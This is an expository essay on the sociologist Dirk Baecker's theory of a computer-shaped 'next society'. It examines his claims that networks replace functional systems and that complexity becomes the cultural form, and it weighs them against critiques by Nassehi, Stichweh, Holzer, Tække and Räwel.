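# Dirk Baecker on networks and complexity in the "next society"

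## What does Baecker take from Luhmann, and why does he expect a new society?

Dirk Baecker (born 1955) is a German sociologist who works on organisations, culture and digital technology. According to his publisher's page (Suhrkamp, *Digitalisation*, 2026), he took his doctorate and his habilitation (the German qualification for a professorship) at Bielefeld under the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, and later held chairs at Witten/Herdecke University and Zeppelin University. In *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft* ("Studies on the next society", 2007), Baecker proposed that the computer will change society as deeply as only language, writing and printing have done before. He developed the idea further in *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0, or the gap the computer leaves", 2018) and *Digitalisierung* (2026).

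Baecker took the name "next society" from the management writer Peter Drucker, who published a survey under that title in *The Economist* in November 2001. Baecker uses it for the society that forms in response to the computer. The word "modern" once meant a passing state, one mode among others. Baecker suggests that "next" may suit a society in which people work out one step at a time under uncertainty, without a ranking of persons or a division into subject fields to orient them.

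### Society as communication

Luhmann (1927–1998) built his sociology on communication. In his theory, a social system consists of communications, not people, and it draws a boundary between itself and everything else by continuing the chain of communications. Baecker explains in *Who Qualifies for Communication?* that each communication momentarily joins a piece of information, someone's utterance of it, and someone else's understanding. The system lasts only if another communication follows. Thoughts and intentions lie outside the system, so a student's boredom changes nothing in a seminar until she yawns and somebody takes the yawn as a comment.

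This definition of society is useful to Baecker because it doesn't restrict communication to human beings, so a machine could in principle take part.

Baecker also takes from Luhmann the idea that modern society is divided by function. In what Luhmann called functional differentiation, politics, the economy, law, science and several other systems each serve one function, and none stands above the others. When a new medicine appears, for example, researchers ask whether it lowers blood pressure, a court asks whether the regulator approved it lawfully, the manufacturer asks whether sales will cover the costs, and a minister asks whether paying for it from public funds will win or lose support. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, so the drug may work and still lose money, and a popular subsidy may break the law. No office can combine these answers into a single judgment of the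 medicine. Electronic Book Review's *Printed Privileges* makes the same point more generally, noting that a politically reasonable decision may go against existing law and that religious belief often contradicts scientific truth.

### The argument from media

Baecker started from a few pages of Luhmann's main work, *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), which Bastos (2013) reconstructs in *A cultural form for the technological society*. Luhmann treated writing, printing and the computer as "catastrophes" in the sense of the mathematician René Thom, turbulent leaps to a different level of organisation that let a system survive an event that would otherwise have destroyed it. Baecker added language at the start of the series. He also concluded that the computer ends functional differentiation, which Luhmann had only hinted at. This step is consistent with how Luhmann saw his own theory,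 which he offered as a proposal in search of competitors, as Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) recall in *Unlocking Luhmann*.

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A new dissemination medium, meaning a new way of spreading communication, opens more possibilities of communication than the existing society can handle.
2. A society can take up the medium on a broad front only if it finds a new structural form and a new cultural form.
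3. The computer is a medium of this kind.
4. So both the structural form and the cultural form of modern society must change.

Luhmann calls this excess a surplus of meaning. The problem is that people have not yet learned to accept or refuse the communications that have become possible, whereas information overload is a problem of quantity. In *Stadtluft macht frei*, a 2009 essay on the city, Baecker therefore rejects the economist's view that a new medium is welcome because it makes it easier to reach an understanding. He argues that language at first made communication harder, because people had to settle who may use which words, and when.

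The same essay has his clearest definitions of the two forms. A structural form is the way a society divides itself up. The medium makes the spread of communication technically possible, and the structural form secures it socially. A cultural form is the idea people use to decide which part of the surplus to take up and which to reject, without reducing what the structure allows.

| Medium | Society | Surplus of meaning | Structural form | Cultural form |
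|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Tribal | References to the absent | Tribes | Boundaries |
| Writing | Ancient | Symbols | Strata | Purpose (telos) |
| Printing | Modern | Criticism | Functional systems | Restless equilibrium |
| Computer | Next | Control | Networks | Complexity |

The last cell is the least settled. Baecker's argument requires that some cultural form must come, but it doesn't determine which one. In 2007 his most promising candidate was "form" in the mathematician George Spencer-Brown's sense, a distinction that marks something definite and carries the indefinite along on its other side. He kept to this in 2009, but his article on communication has "system" instead. Complexity, roughly a relation between units that people can deal with but never fully understand, has its own chapter in the 2018 book. It also fills the cell in *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft*, a teaching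 diagram from gwb.schule.at based on the 2007 and 2018 books.

In the 2007 foreword, Baecker writes that society confines a new medium to peripheral use where structure and culture fail to change. This brings the second premise close to being true by definition, because whether a medium counts as major or peripheral then depends on whether society changed. The argument therefore depends on the historical cases, of which Baecker works out printing most fully.

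### How printing made modern society

On his account, before printing, people sorted written claims by asking, as Aristotle had, what end something served and whether the means suited it. They could reject whatever failed this test, and magic was the main thing they rejected.

Printing made this test inadequate. Presses produced books, leaflets, banknotes, court judgments and school reports in thousands of copies, and readers could compare them, which Baecker says nobody had expected. Comparison lets readers draw conclusions that no author intended. For example, two printed herbals might prescribe opposite cures for the same fever. Both name healing as their purpose, so purpose no longer distinguishes them. A reader could start to wonder whose interests each book serves and publish a third against both. This is the surplus of criticism, in which anybody can find fault with anything and each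 correction adds another text to criticize.

A society ordered by rank could not handle this criticism. According to Bastos, Luhmann thought that no dynasty or territory could handle the uncertainty that printing brought. Functional systems could, because they sort criticism by subject. Doubts about the fever cure go to science, where they count as hypotheses. Complaints about the apothecary's prices go to the market, and a quarrel over his licence goes to court. Baecker compares the result to a library that shelves its books by field. Criticism never stops, but a dispute in one field need not undermine the others.

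Baecker turns to Descartes to explain how people could live with answers that would not last. He reads "I think, therefore I am" as advice to relate whatever happens to yourself, accept that it makes you who you are for the moment, and expect something else to do the same straight afterwards. Stability then comes from the movement itself, which is what "restless equilibrium" means. Baecker finds the same idea in Jean-Baptiste Say's economic doctrine that every supply creates its own demand. People also judge communications differently. They ask less what a decision is ultimately for and more whether its field can carry on afterwards, such as whether further politics remains possible after a political decision, further business after an investment, or further research after a hypothesis. The idea of purpose survived inside organisations. Baecker remarks that business economists uphold it there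 to calm themselves and others, although everyone knows that no strategy follows from it.

The mechanism is coherent, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Baecker treats Descartes and Say as representative of whole populations, and his list of the movements that dealt with the surplus spans some three centuries, from the Renaissance to the French Revolution. Trade, religious war and the growth of the territorial state could each have helped produce separate systems of law, politics and economy in that time. He offers no comparison that would isolate the effect of the press.

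### Why the computer

Baecker looks for the same sequence with the computer, but at an earlier stage. The reader of a book can ask who wrote it and what the author wanted. On a screen, he wrote in 2007, numbers and texts scroll past without reliable information about their source or intention, and users can decide only whether they can do something with them here and now. In the 2009 essay, he adds the cases of securities traders at their Reuters terminals, doctors with diagnostic software, engineers with design programs and soldiers on computerised battlefields, who all base what they say and do on calculations they can neither follow nor check. The result is a surplus of control, in which programs take part in communication on terms set by their own code.

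In the article on communication, Baecker thought that computers were probably not yet taking part in communication. In a later public lecture, *Digitalisation and the next society* (Baecker, 2019), he started from the view that machines were now doing so for the first time.

Baecker connects his argument to functional differentiation most directly in the 2026 book, where he writes that the computer treats all data as equal. A company can combine political, economic, scientific, religious and artistic data to suit its business model, without regard for the criteria by which modern people learned to keep them apart. In the case of the medicine, one database might hold trial results, prescriptions, share prices and voters' complaints in a single format. This is a reason to expect strain on the old divisions, but they may still hold, because a court can still ask its own legal question about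 mixed data.

### Doubts about the scheme

Baecker raised most of the obvious objections himself in the 2007 foreword. He concedes that one could argue that photography, film, the telephone and television matter at least as much as his four media, or doubt that language is a dissemination medium at all. He also asks whether it makes sense to assign each society one dominant medium, one structure and one culture when every society is so varied. Media historians, he suggests, might do better to start from variety and ambiguity, as those who follow Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan do.

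Baecker has two replies about film and television, and neither is quite sufficient. In the article on communication, he ranks television with the potato, the plough and gunpowder as a secondary invention, one that more important inventions in the spreading of communication enabled or demanded. He gives film and television much more weight in the opening essay of the 2007 book, where he writes that recorded sound and moving images turn communication into something people perceive. Neither argument nor critical reading can bring it into order, and viewers fall under its spell or reject it wholesale. Saying no to a picture is much harder than saying no to a text. The computer, he continues, goes beyond this problem. But by a surplus of meaning he means a flood of communication that the existing tests cannot sort, so film and television as he describes them satisfy the first premise. He seems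 to exclude them because no new division of society followed them, which assumes what the scheme is supposed to show.

Luhmann's *The Reality of the Mass Media* groups printing, photographic and electronic copying, and broadcasting together because they all spread communication in quantity to receivers whom nobody has determined in advance. On that view television extends the age of print, which helps Baecker date the next society from the computer instead. The telephone falls outside Luhmann's group, however, and Baecker's 2026 book complicates the dating further. It groups computers with the telegraph, telephone, radio and television as electronic media, and cites McLuhan for the view that their near-instant transmission marks the break with print society. If speed makes the break, the next society began with the telegraph. To keep the computer as the threshold, Baecker has to rely on its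 capacity to store data and calculate with them, which the older electronic media lack.

His answer to the charge of oversimplifying is more modest, and I think more persuasive as far as it goes.

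## What does Baecker take from Luhmann, and why does he expect a new society?

Baecker offers a sketch rather than a universal history, and judges it by what it lets an observer see. In the 2007 foreword he admits that his studies violate a historian's duty of care. By his own count they span four million years, so imprecision and leaps are unavoidable. He was surprised that he could distinguish the theatre, family or university of one epoch from its counterpart in another by asking only what surplus a medium produces and how people reduce it. This supports using the scheme as a tool for observation. It gives much less support to a forecast, because a scheme can be useful for sorting three past societies even if no fourth is coming.

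Baecker calls the passage he builds on one of the most speculative in Luhmann's book. In it, Luhmann says that all media of communication, including money, power, truth and love, produce a surplus, but he works the idea out only for the media that spread communication. Baecker does the same and leaves the other media to later research.

Baecker answers the worry about one structure and one culture per society by saying that the epochs overlap. New media do not replace old ones. People still talk, write letters and read print, and Baecker insists that none of this has become easier because they can also search the internet. The old cultural forms therefore stay in use beneath the newer ones and collide with them. He explains fundamentalism as one such collision, in which followers apply the ancient idea that everything has its proper place to conditions that printing and the computer have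 long since set in motion. He writes in the foreword that the four structures and cultures are mixed together in any present situation, with a good deal of friction.

The idea that older social structures persist beneath newer ones makes Baecker's scheme more believable but harder to test. If functional systems persist beneath networks, as strata and tribes persisted beneath functional systems, then a working parliament or an independent court is not evidence against a next society.

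## What does Baecker mean by networks and by complexity?

What would count as evidence for a next society depends on what Baecker means by a network. He takes the concept from the American sociologist Harrison White (1930–2024), and it differs from the usual diagram in which lines join points of one kind, such as friends or computers. Degenne, Godart and Grossetti recount White's vital contribution to the analysis of social networks in *Harrison White, the Pioneer of Network Analysis* (2025).

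### Networks after Harrison White

In *Identity and Control* (1992), White argued that people's identities come out of their attempts to control one another. Social life is uncertain, in his view, and people make these attempts to find a footing in it. He therefore held that people and organisations form ties before they have settled characters, though the opposite order may seem more natural.

In the article on communication, Baecker stresses that the elements of such a network can be very different from one another. They can include people, organisations, stories, practices, tools and places, as long as each gains its identity from its attempts to control the others and from their attempts to control it.

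Suppose the new medicine from the first section connects a manufacturer, a patients' forum, a hospital, a dosing app and an often-repeated story of a recovery. The manufacturer pays for the forum's meetings to win goodwill. Members of the forum press the hospital to prescribe the drug, and doctors point to the app's warnings when they refuse. After a year, the forum has become a campaign group and the hospital has a reputation for caution, neither of which was true before. The app has no intentions, but it counts as an element of the network because its default doses limit what doctors readily do, and doctors' complaints lead the programmers to change those defaults.

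In a passage that Plönges quotes in *Eine neue Kunst für eine neue Gesellschaft?*, Baecker applies this to the details of conversation. He reads every hesitation, burst of enthusiasm and nuance of wording as work on an identity while attempts at control shift around it.

"Networks do not have boundaries, systems do," Baecker writes in the article on communication. He calls "system" an operational notion because a system consists of one type of operation, and each operation leads to another of the same type. Science, for example, continues as long as one claim to truth leads to another. It has a boundary because it includes only such claims, so the story of the recovery stays outside until a researcher turns it into a case report. "Network" is a structural notion that describes what connects with what. Its elements need not have any operation in common, so a network can connect the story,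 the app and the hospital without making them alike.

This contrast creates a difficulty for Baecker's scheme. Tribes, strata and functional systems all have boundaries, and it is hard to see how a society could divide itself into networks if networks have none.

### Control projects

Baecker identifies a network by an undertaking instead of a boundary. In the essay on the city, he treats each network as a "control project" that may succeed or fail. Its elements have identities fragile enough to link up, hold firm when necessary and separate again. Some networks dissolve as fast as they form. Others last only while nobody mentions them, as a tacit understanding between business rivals might, and some consist only of the talk about them.

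In the 2007 foreword, Baecker suggests that the best way to understand the next society is as a population of control projects. These projects complement, cross and make demands on one another, but no order of rank or function assigns them their places. He compares them to tribes living side by side, but notes that, unlike tribes, they are not units of the same kind. He calls the result "ecological", meaning that different orders exist as neighbours without any overall plan or shared meaning.

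Baecker finds a model for this in art. An artist makes a work that documents how it copes with circumstances beyond its control, and he thinks the same pattern may appear in new companies, love affairs, political movements and church schisms. In *Mustern oder netzwerken?* (2020), a review that covers the book *4.0*, Scheffer describes digital networks as fleeting ties that users make and drop with each click, and that cross the boundaries of the functional systems. He considers the climate movement Fridays for Future partly a product of these networks, since social media amplified what its supporters were doing at the same time in many places.

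But White meant his theory for social life in general. Merchant families in Renaissance Florence already sought control through marriages, loans and stories about their ancestors, so control projects can't mark the start of a new epoch. Baecker needs to explain why networks should now become the main way society secures the spread of communication. In a 2011 thesis that Plönges reproduces, he claims that the network replaces functional differentiation as the structural form, and that tensions between unlike things replace the separate rationalities of each field. He doesn't give a cause for the change in that thesis, but he does in the 2026 book.

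### Combinable data and personal profiles

Computers hold data from every field in a common format. Baecker concludes from this that any event, whether physical or symbolic, emotional or rational, can now disturb or support any other. For instance, an insurer might set a premium by combining a customer's running times, late-night purchases and signature on a petition. He thinks this connectivity undermines traditional institutions. They are replaced by "enterprises", which break up familiar bundles of data and find opportunities where others see nothing.

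This fills in much of what White's general theory leaves open. People could always connect unlike things, but somebody who knew both sides usually had to translate. A common format makes the connection easy and routine. But Baecker writes in the same book that when people convert something into data, they lose its place among the neighbouring things that gave it a concrete meaning. The petition may have been about a local playground, but the insurer's file need not include that.

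Baecker expects individuals to change along with the data. He uses "identity" here more narrowly than White does, to mean the self that modern people kept recognisable as they moved between roles, organisations and functional systems. It was important that they remained opaque to others. Because a party could not know how a particular citizen would vote, and a shop could not know what a particular customer would buy, politicians and merchants had to keep paying attention to what people wanted.

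People now work on a profile instead, so that others in the network can address them and will find them attractive. Baecker borrows the idea from the philosophers Hans-Georg Moeller and Paul D'Ambrosio, who call it "profilicity". A profile has to both imitate others and be unmistakable. A job-seeker lists the standard skills because recruiters search for them, and adds a detail that no competitor has. Baecker is struck by how well this wish to be identifiable suits those with an interest in identifying people.

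He also cites an estimate that a person's earlier behaviour and current contacts are enough to predict about 40 per cent of the variance in what that person does. More than half of the variance remains unexplained, so a company that has these profiles still doesn't understand the people in them, but it can influence them. Baecker calls this kind of relation complex.

### Complexity and control

Baecker's article on communication, which he finished in 2009 or later, gives two definitions of complexity. Under one, something is complex if it has many elements and many relations between them, and both keep changing. The number of possible relations grows much faster than the number of elements. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. If each of the 45 pairs may or may not be on speaking terms, there are about 35 trillion possible patterns among the ten people. A large group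 can't maintain all its possible relations. Luhmann therefore defined complexity as a set of elements that connect only selectively, as Baecker (2023) recalls in his Berlin talk *Zum Umgang mit Komplexität in der Systemtheorie*.

The other definition, which matters more for his argument, is that a complex unit has two complementary sides, neither of which reduces to the other. In the talk he compares this to complex numbers. A number such as 3 + 4i has a real part, 3, and an imaginary part, 4, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians draw the two parts at right angles, and no sum of real numbers yields 4i. Both 3 + 4i and 4 + 3i have size 5, so recording only the size loses the difference between them.

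The analogy has limits. Mathematicians have exact rules for combining the two parts and can even turn one into the other by multiplying by i. Baecker has no such rules for society, and in the preface to the 2026 book he insists that nobody can compute it.

Language is Baecker's best example of a complex phenomenon. A speaker has to continue a sentence in a way that is likely enough for communication to go on, and a listener has to be able to perceive and follow it. Language therefore needs both communication and consciousness, and neither determines it alone. This is why the same words can work in one situation and fail in another.

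Complexity in this sense rules out understanding and leaves only control, according to the article on communication. Baecker takes this idea from the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Control here applies to oneself and one's own part in the interaction, not to the other side, and Baecker calls it "another word for the buildup and use of a memory".

Suppose a nurse can't explain why an infusion pump is sounding its alarm. She straightens the tube and the alarm stops. On another night this fails, but changing the battery helps. After some weeks of remembering what she did each time and what followed, she can deal with most alarms. She knows no more about the pump's code than before and has changed only her own conduct.

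Ashby also worked out a limit on such control, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose the pump can have six faults, the nurse has three responses, and any single response leads to a different result for each fault. However well she chooses, at least two different results remain, because six divided by three is two. She needs at least six responses to get the same good result every time. In general, the number of different outcomes can't fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

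This limit helps explain why computers worry Baecker. A machine with a larger memory and more possible responses can adjust to people better than they can adjust to it, and he concedes that people may face forms of control superior to their own. Ashby's later work complicates the contrast between control and understanding. In 1970 he and Roger Conant argued that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If they are right, the nurse's memory gradually becomes a rough model of the pump, so she understands at least something about it.

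### Spencer-Brown's form

Before he turned to complexity, Baecker saw the coming cultural form in Spencer-Brown's "form". *Die Form der Kultur* explains that the calculus behind it has a single operation, drawing a distinction. This produces a marked inside and an unmarked outside, and the form consists of both sides and the distinction between them.

A doctor who tells a patient "your heart is fine" marks one finding and leaves everything she did not examine on the unmarked side. If she adds "I haven't tested your lungs", she includes in her report the difference between what she examined and what she didn't. Spencer-Brown calls this step re-entry, and it lets the patient see that the finding is a selection.

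Baecker connects this with the American mathematician Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which a message is informative only in relation to the other messages that someone could have sent. If a doctor says "fine," the word means little to a patient who doesn't know what else the doctor might have said. For an engineer, the set of possible messages is fixed in advance, but Baecker argues that in society people construct the set along with the message, so two patients may hear different things in the same word.

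Baecker chooses form because people now have to decide at once, although everyone can see that the information is incomplete, not least because computers take part in the communication. In the essay on the city, he says that sufficient information about insufficient information has to be enough. He calls the observation of form friendly to errors and ignorance because it stops any expert from claiming to have explained a matter completely and leaves room for surprises.

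### One idea under several names

According to Bastos, Luhmann first proposed "form", and even in 2007 Baecker did not use it everywhere. In the article *Communication with Computers*, Baecker (2007) preferred "temporal form". He starts from Luhmann's remark that whoever feeds data into a computer doesn't know what will later come out. A distinction that is adequate when someone enters the data may therefore be inadequate when someone else retrieves them.

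Baecker's candidate in the article on communication was "system". This put him close to White, who according to Bastos expected that concept to reorganise the rhetoric of culture. The choice seems odd because Baecker insists that networks, unlike systems, have no boundaries. A possible explanation is that people who live in networks need an idea that helps them draw provisional boundaries for themselves.

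Baecker's chapter on complexity in *4.0* is titled "Complexity, neither causality nor chance". In his 2023 Berlin talk, he explicitly called complexity one of the best current candidates for the cultural form of the next society, though he left room for others.

There is good evidence that these names belong to one line of thought. Baecker combines all of them in the article on communication, where he defines a complex unit as a distinction whose two sides are a system and an environment, neither reducible to the other. He also suggests there that the memory of past interaction, which has complexity as one of its features, may be the same thing as a system. Further evidence comes from the publisher's description of his book on the observer, according to which he uses Spencer-Brown's calculus to treat the observer as a difference and so as complexity.

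"Form" and "complexity" still differ in meaning. The unmarked side of a form is indefinite, like everything the doctor has not examined, whereas the imaginary part of a complex number is as definite as the real part. Baecker's move from form to complexity replaces the relation between the known and the unknown with a relation between two things that people may know quite well but can't merge. For example, an accountant may know the hospital's budget in detail and a doctor may know a patient's pain in detail, but no unit of measurement covers both.

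In his essay on the city, Baecker assigns complexity to the modern city. He uses the word for what planners discovered when they applied their plans to something that had an order, although nobody could put it in order. If complexity in this broad sense was already a modern discovery, it can't distinguish the next society from the modern one. Only the narrower sense from 2023 can, and only if ordinary people come to rely on complexity in that sense as they once relied on purpose.

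### How complexity differs from admitting ignorance

Someone who merely admits ignorance has no reason to accept one communication and reject another. To work as a cultural form, complexity has to exclude something, as purpose once excluded magic.

In his 2023 talk, Baecker says that complexity takes the place of Kant's reason, which stood above the senses at the top of a hierarchy of human faculties. He describes the body, consciousness and communication as competing, supporting one another and coming into conflict, and says they coordinate only temporarily. Norms, values and institutions help them do so, but may stop convincing people at any moment. This suggests that people in a culture of complexity would reject any message in which one side claims to settle the whole matter, whether it comes from a nationalist who derives everyone's place from their people or an engineer who trusts technology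 to arrange the world rationally.

Describing something as complex also requires decisions that admitting ignorance does not. Baecker points out that whoever gives the description has to name a unity and choose which elements to count. A health minister who speaks of "the hospital" as one thing has made such a choice, and so has a reporter who counts its wards, unpaid bills or deaths. Each could have chosen differently and can be asked why. Control also requires discipline, because a nurse who doesn't understand her pump still has to remember what she tried.

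This works better for rejecting messages than for accepting them. Suppose two diagnostic programs recommend different treatments, and both list what they have not taken into account. Since neither recommendation is presented as complete, complexity gives the doctor no reason to prefer one. She can go by her past experience with each program, but that helps only if the present case resembles earlier ones. Otherwise she will probably ask which treatment is more likely to make the patient well, which is the ancient test of purpose. Baecker can accept this, since he holds that the older cultural forms remain in use, but it makes complexity less important than its place in his scheme suggests.

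It is also unclear how many people have adopted it. In the 2007 foreword, Baecker leaves the diagnosis of structural forms to science but says that cultural forms concern everyone, because people's hearts and minds are attached to them, wistfully to the old ones and hesitantly to the new. In the 2023 talk, he says that complexity is slowly but surely prevailing, and shortly afterwards that resistance to it is enormous. He offers no evidence there of which tendency is stronger.

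## Have networks displaced functional systems?

When Baecker writes that networks take the place of functional systems, he could mean that networks are becoming the primary division of society (the strong reading), or that functional systems keep that position and networks run across them (the weak reading). Even on the strong reading, courts, markets and laboratories can carry on. Luhmann thought that older divisions survive inside newer ones, which is why world politics still consists of many similar states and organisations still rank their staff.

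The dispute therefore depends on what "primary" means. In *Algorithmic Differentiation of Society*, Jesper Tække (2022) sets out Luhmann's criterion that the primary form determines how the parts of a society can connect. In a society of ranks, a noble family could gain or lose standing, but science could never have taken the nobility's place, because that order had no position for a unit defined by its subject matter. On the strong reading, networks now determine which connections between politics, law, business and science are possible, while on the weak reading functional systems still do so and networks use the possibilities those systems leave open.

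Baecker's programmatic statements favour the strong reading. His 2011 thesis is that the network replaces functional differentiation, and Tække finds the same claim in *4.0*. Scheffer's review of that book describes a milder change, in which networks overlay a society whose functional divisions still exist. Baecker's 2021 essay on correction also fits the milder reading, since he still works with functional systems there. These statements are compatible if networks have become primary and functional systems persist beneath them. His scheme of four epochs requires networks to be at least primary, because the modern structural form would still be in force if they were only an overlay.

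### The case for continuity

The Munich sociologist Armin Nassehi, who also builds on Luhmann, asks in *Patterns* (2024; German original *Muster*, 2019) which problem digitalisation solves. His answer starts long before the computer. According to Heilmann's (2020) review, Nassehi argues that people in a society of ranks could read a stranger's position from outward signs. Rulers could easily describe this order, even if they had trouble enforcing it. Once politics, the economy and science each sorted people in their own way, nobody could see the whole order just by looking.

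Statisticians made some social patterns visible by turning people's characteristics into numbers and combining them. A table of spouses' characteristics, for example, shows a pattern in who marries whom, even though every couple may regard their marriage as a private matter. Nassehi calls this kind of observation digital even when a clerk does it by hand. In his account, computers intensify a practice that modern society already needed, so he has no reason to look for a new division of society.

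Baecker adds that functional systems and computers are technically compatible. Each functional system builds enormous variety on a simple two-valued distinction, such as paying or not paying, as a computer does with zeros and ones.

Heilmann rejects this parallel. Love and religious transcendence don't come in countable units the way payments do. A code also spares people from processing data, since a seller can forget why the customer wanted the goods once the money arrives. He also doubts the first argument. Lawyers and scientists see society differently because they ask different questions, and a larger database won't merge those questions. His complaint that Nassehi's definition doesn't distinguish the clerk from a self-learning program matters most for Baecker, because Baecker's case depends on machines doing something in communication that pencils never did.

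Scheffer quotes Nassehi's suspicion that talk of projects stays too close to the way society describes itself. Nassehi directs this at everyone who equates the digital with fluidity, but it also counts against Baecker's "control projects". Start-ups and campaign groups like to call their work a project, and a sociologist who adopts the word may be repeating their publicity.

Rudolf Stichweh (2014), in *Differenzierung und Entdifferenzierung*, argues from history and doesn't discuss Baecker. He sees functional systems multiplying, with mass media, sport and perhaps tourism joining the older ones in the twentieth century. He knows of no functional system that the literature suggests has vanished or lost much of its importance in 250 years. At the Iguazu Falls, which had been reorganised around tourism, he noticed that admission depended on a ticket and not on citizenship of a neighbouring state,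 and that wooden walkways steered visitors towards the views they would want to photograph.

Stichweh sees networks as among the structures that developed together with functional systems. People who do not belong entirely to one clan or estate are free to form loose ties, which require only a little common ground. If he is right, networks depend on the functional order that Baecker expects them to replace.

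Stichweh's history of science also weakens the evidence from combined data. Nineteenth-century scientists insisted on pure research, but science later formed links with the rest of society through patents from about 1900, science policy from about 1910, expensive apparatus that needed outside money after the Second World War, and ethical scrutiny from perhaps 1970. Stichweh thinks that many such links protect the autonomy of science, presumably because no single partner can dictate terms. A database that joins trial results to share prices may be another such link.

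However, the survival of every functional system is weaker evidence against displacement than it seems. According to Tække, Luhmann believed that the fiction of a continuing hierarchy concealed the rise of functional systems until well into the eighteenth century. An observer in 1750 could still have found every estate in place. The appearance of new functional systems is better evidence, because a form of order in decline should not be spreading to new areas such as waterfalls.

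Boris Holzer's *Die Differenzierung von Netzwerk, Interaktion und Gesellschaft* explains the mechanism that Stichweh only sketches. In a tribal society, Holzer argues, kinship connects nearly everyone, so society and network largely coincide. Today anybody can in principle contact anybody, and every network leaves out most of the possible contacts. Functional systems then give people reasons to seek contacts beyond their immediate surroundings. Holzer borrows the example of a specialist in Ugric languages who wants to discuss conditional clauses and can't simply ask a neighbor. Functional systems also let one acquaintance provide access to several fields, because the same person is a voter, a customer, a patient and perhaps somebody's colleague. Holzer concludes that networks are so prominent in modern society because that society is not itself a network.

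He restricts the argument to personal networks, whereas Baecker's networks also contain apps and stories. The point about selection still applies to Baecker's networks, because a network that included everything would be identical to society and would not divide anything.

### Two other next societies

Tække agrees with Baecker that functional differentiation is losing its dominance, but he is the only one of these rivals to argue explicitly against networks, Baecker's candidate to replace it. His objection comes from Luhmann, who saw networks as chains of favours and useful friendships that survive from older societies and now draw on people's positions in organisations. Networks can exploit a system's ability to continue itself (Luhmann's "autopoiesis"), but cannot produce it above the level of personal encounters. Tække calls them parasites and concludes that they can't be the basic division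 of anything. He adds that even on Facebook, the company governs users' networks through its algorithms.

This objection concerns patronage, but Baecker took his concept of a network from White. Tække acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that Baecker could not use Luhmann here and relied on an "odd team" of Manuel Castells, Bruno Latour and White. But he doesn't show that networks as these three describe them are also parasites.

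He instead proposes "algorithmic differentiation", in which programs admit people to some social processes and exclude them from others, case by case, based on whichever of their characteristics are relevant. In schools, he expects statistical calculations to displace the theories teachers use to reflect on teaching. Functional systems continue on the surface, but each is tightly tied to artificial intelligence, which becomes a centre present everywhere.

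Tække describes the new form as segmented, stratified, functional and centralised all at once, so it is hard to say what such a form would rule out. He also draws on China's social credit system, but he holds that China never fully developed functional differentiation, so the example can't show functional differentiation coming to an end.

Jörg Räwel's *Die nächste Gesellschaft* (2022) shares Baecker's title phrase but little else, and mentions him only in a footnote. Räwel treats technology as secondary. He argues that most people already believe society is the sum of the individuals in it, a view that Luhmann's theory denies. Because digital communication can address everyone personally, it lets people rebuild society to match this belief. Räwel compares this to a story by the psychologist Paul Watzlawick, in which a man who wants to borrow a hammer talks himself into thinking that his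 neighbour dislikes him and then shouts at the neighbour, which probably makes the belief true. Räwel also reverses Jürgen Habermas's warning that money and power were colonising everyday life, and speaks of persons colonising the systems.

He considers functional differentiation still primary, but asks whether the next society will take the form of an organisation. This candidate has an advantage over Baecker's because an organisation has members and so a clear boundary. But people join an organisation by an explicit step and can leave it again, as Stichweh points out, whereas they cannot resign from society.

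### How could something without boundaries divide a society?

Baecker holds that systems, unlike networks, have boundaries. In Luhmann's theory, differentiation means that systems form inside a system, each treating the rest of society as its environment. Dividing society into networks therefore seems contradictory.

*Es gibt keine sozialen Systeme* ("There are no social systems") doesn't address this objection, but it contains material for a reply. In it, Baecker drops the assumption with which Luhmann began *Soziale Systeme* (1984), that systems exist. He argues that systems exist for observers, and that sociologists who speak of a system are describing something complex and must be ready to correct their description. He finds the same attitude in Leibniz and Kant, who used the concept of system to form expectations rather than to list what exists. A systems theory of this kind competes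 with theories of fields, games and networks, and observers can judge each by what it lets them describe. Baecker writes that the concept of the network adds a structural side to the description of communication, from which sociologists can work out how the people involved reckon with uncertainty and risk.

On this view, a network needs no boundary of its own, because an observer decides where to stop following the connections. A sociologist studying the new medicine might include the patients' forum but not the forum's landlord, and would have to defend that choice.

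The reply works, but it changes the claim. If tribes, strata and functional systems are also descriptions, then "networks have replaced functional systems" means that sociologists now do better with the concept of networks than with that of functional systems. This is a claim about sociology, and it could be true even if society had hardly changed. In a footnote, Baecker goes further and suggests reserving the word "system" for an organism in its environment. Society would then not count as a system, and it would have no subsystems for networks to displace.

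Participants, not only sociologists, draw boundaries between functional systems. A judge who refuses to hear an argument about election prospects keeps politics out of the verdict. Baecker might answer that participants in a network also exclude people, for instance by no longer returning their calls. A division also doesn't require sharp boundaries, and Stichweh himself allows functional systems to overlap like the scales of a fish, with unclear borders. But he also requires that communications in a system connect to others of the same system, and networks have no equivalent rule. In a network, almost anything can follow anything else as long as somebody gains a foothold by it, so Baecker needs to say what makes a later event part of the same network.

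### What would count against the thesis?

Scheffer thinks the quarrel between Baecker and Nassehi is largely empirical and calls for close studies of work in parliaments, courts, laboratories and firms. Luhmann's criterion suggests that if networks determine which connections are possible, such studies should find networks regularly overriding a functional system's own test when the two conflict, and the people involved treating this as normal.

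Holzer offers a way to tell whether networks have displaced functional systems. In a society of ranks, favouring your own connections is normal. In modern society it seems illegitimate, because a functional system is supposed to treat everyone by the same criteria, so people tend to hide it. As long as a minister who gives a contract to a friend has to deny favouritism, the functional order still sets the standard. If ministers began to cite friendship as a qualification, and auditors accepted it, the strong reading would be much more plausible. The indicator is imperfect. Holzer notes that women's networks and networks of campaigning organisations advertise themselves openly, perhaps because they aim to compensate for the discreet networks of the powerful.

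Tække comes closest to evidence of such a change with a case from Ben Williamson's *Big Data in Education* (2017). Scientists, Silicon Valley companies, politicians and investors came together around a shared hope for data-driven schooling, and their hopes shaped the specifications of classroom software. Tække sees the borders between the systems weakening. But he concedes that politics, science and business were just as tightly linked in the American military-industrial complex after the Second World War, when few computers were in use.

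The thesis is harder to refute because the change it describes may be slow and hard to see. Luhmann expected a new form to mature unseen inside the old one, and by Tække's account the shift after printing took a couple of centuries. If evidence is missing, a defender of Baecker can always reply that the change needs more time. The thesis becomes testable only if it also specifies what should already be visible, as Baecker's remark about connectivity and traditional institutions begins to do.

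Each of the rival accounts can describe a social media platform that ranks news, sells advertising and enforces its own rules, but a different observation would count against each one.

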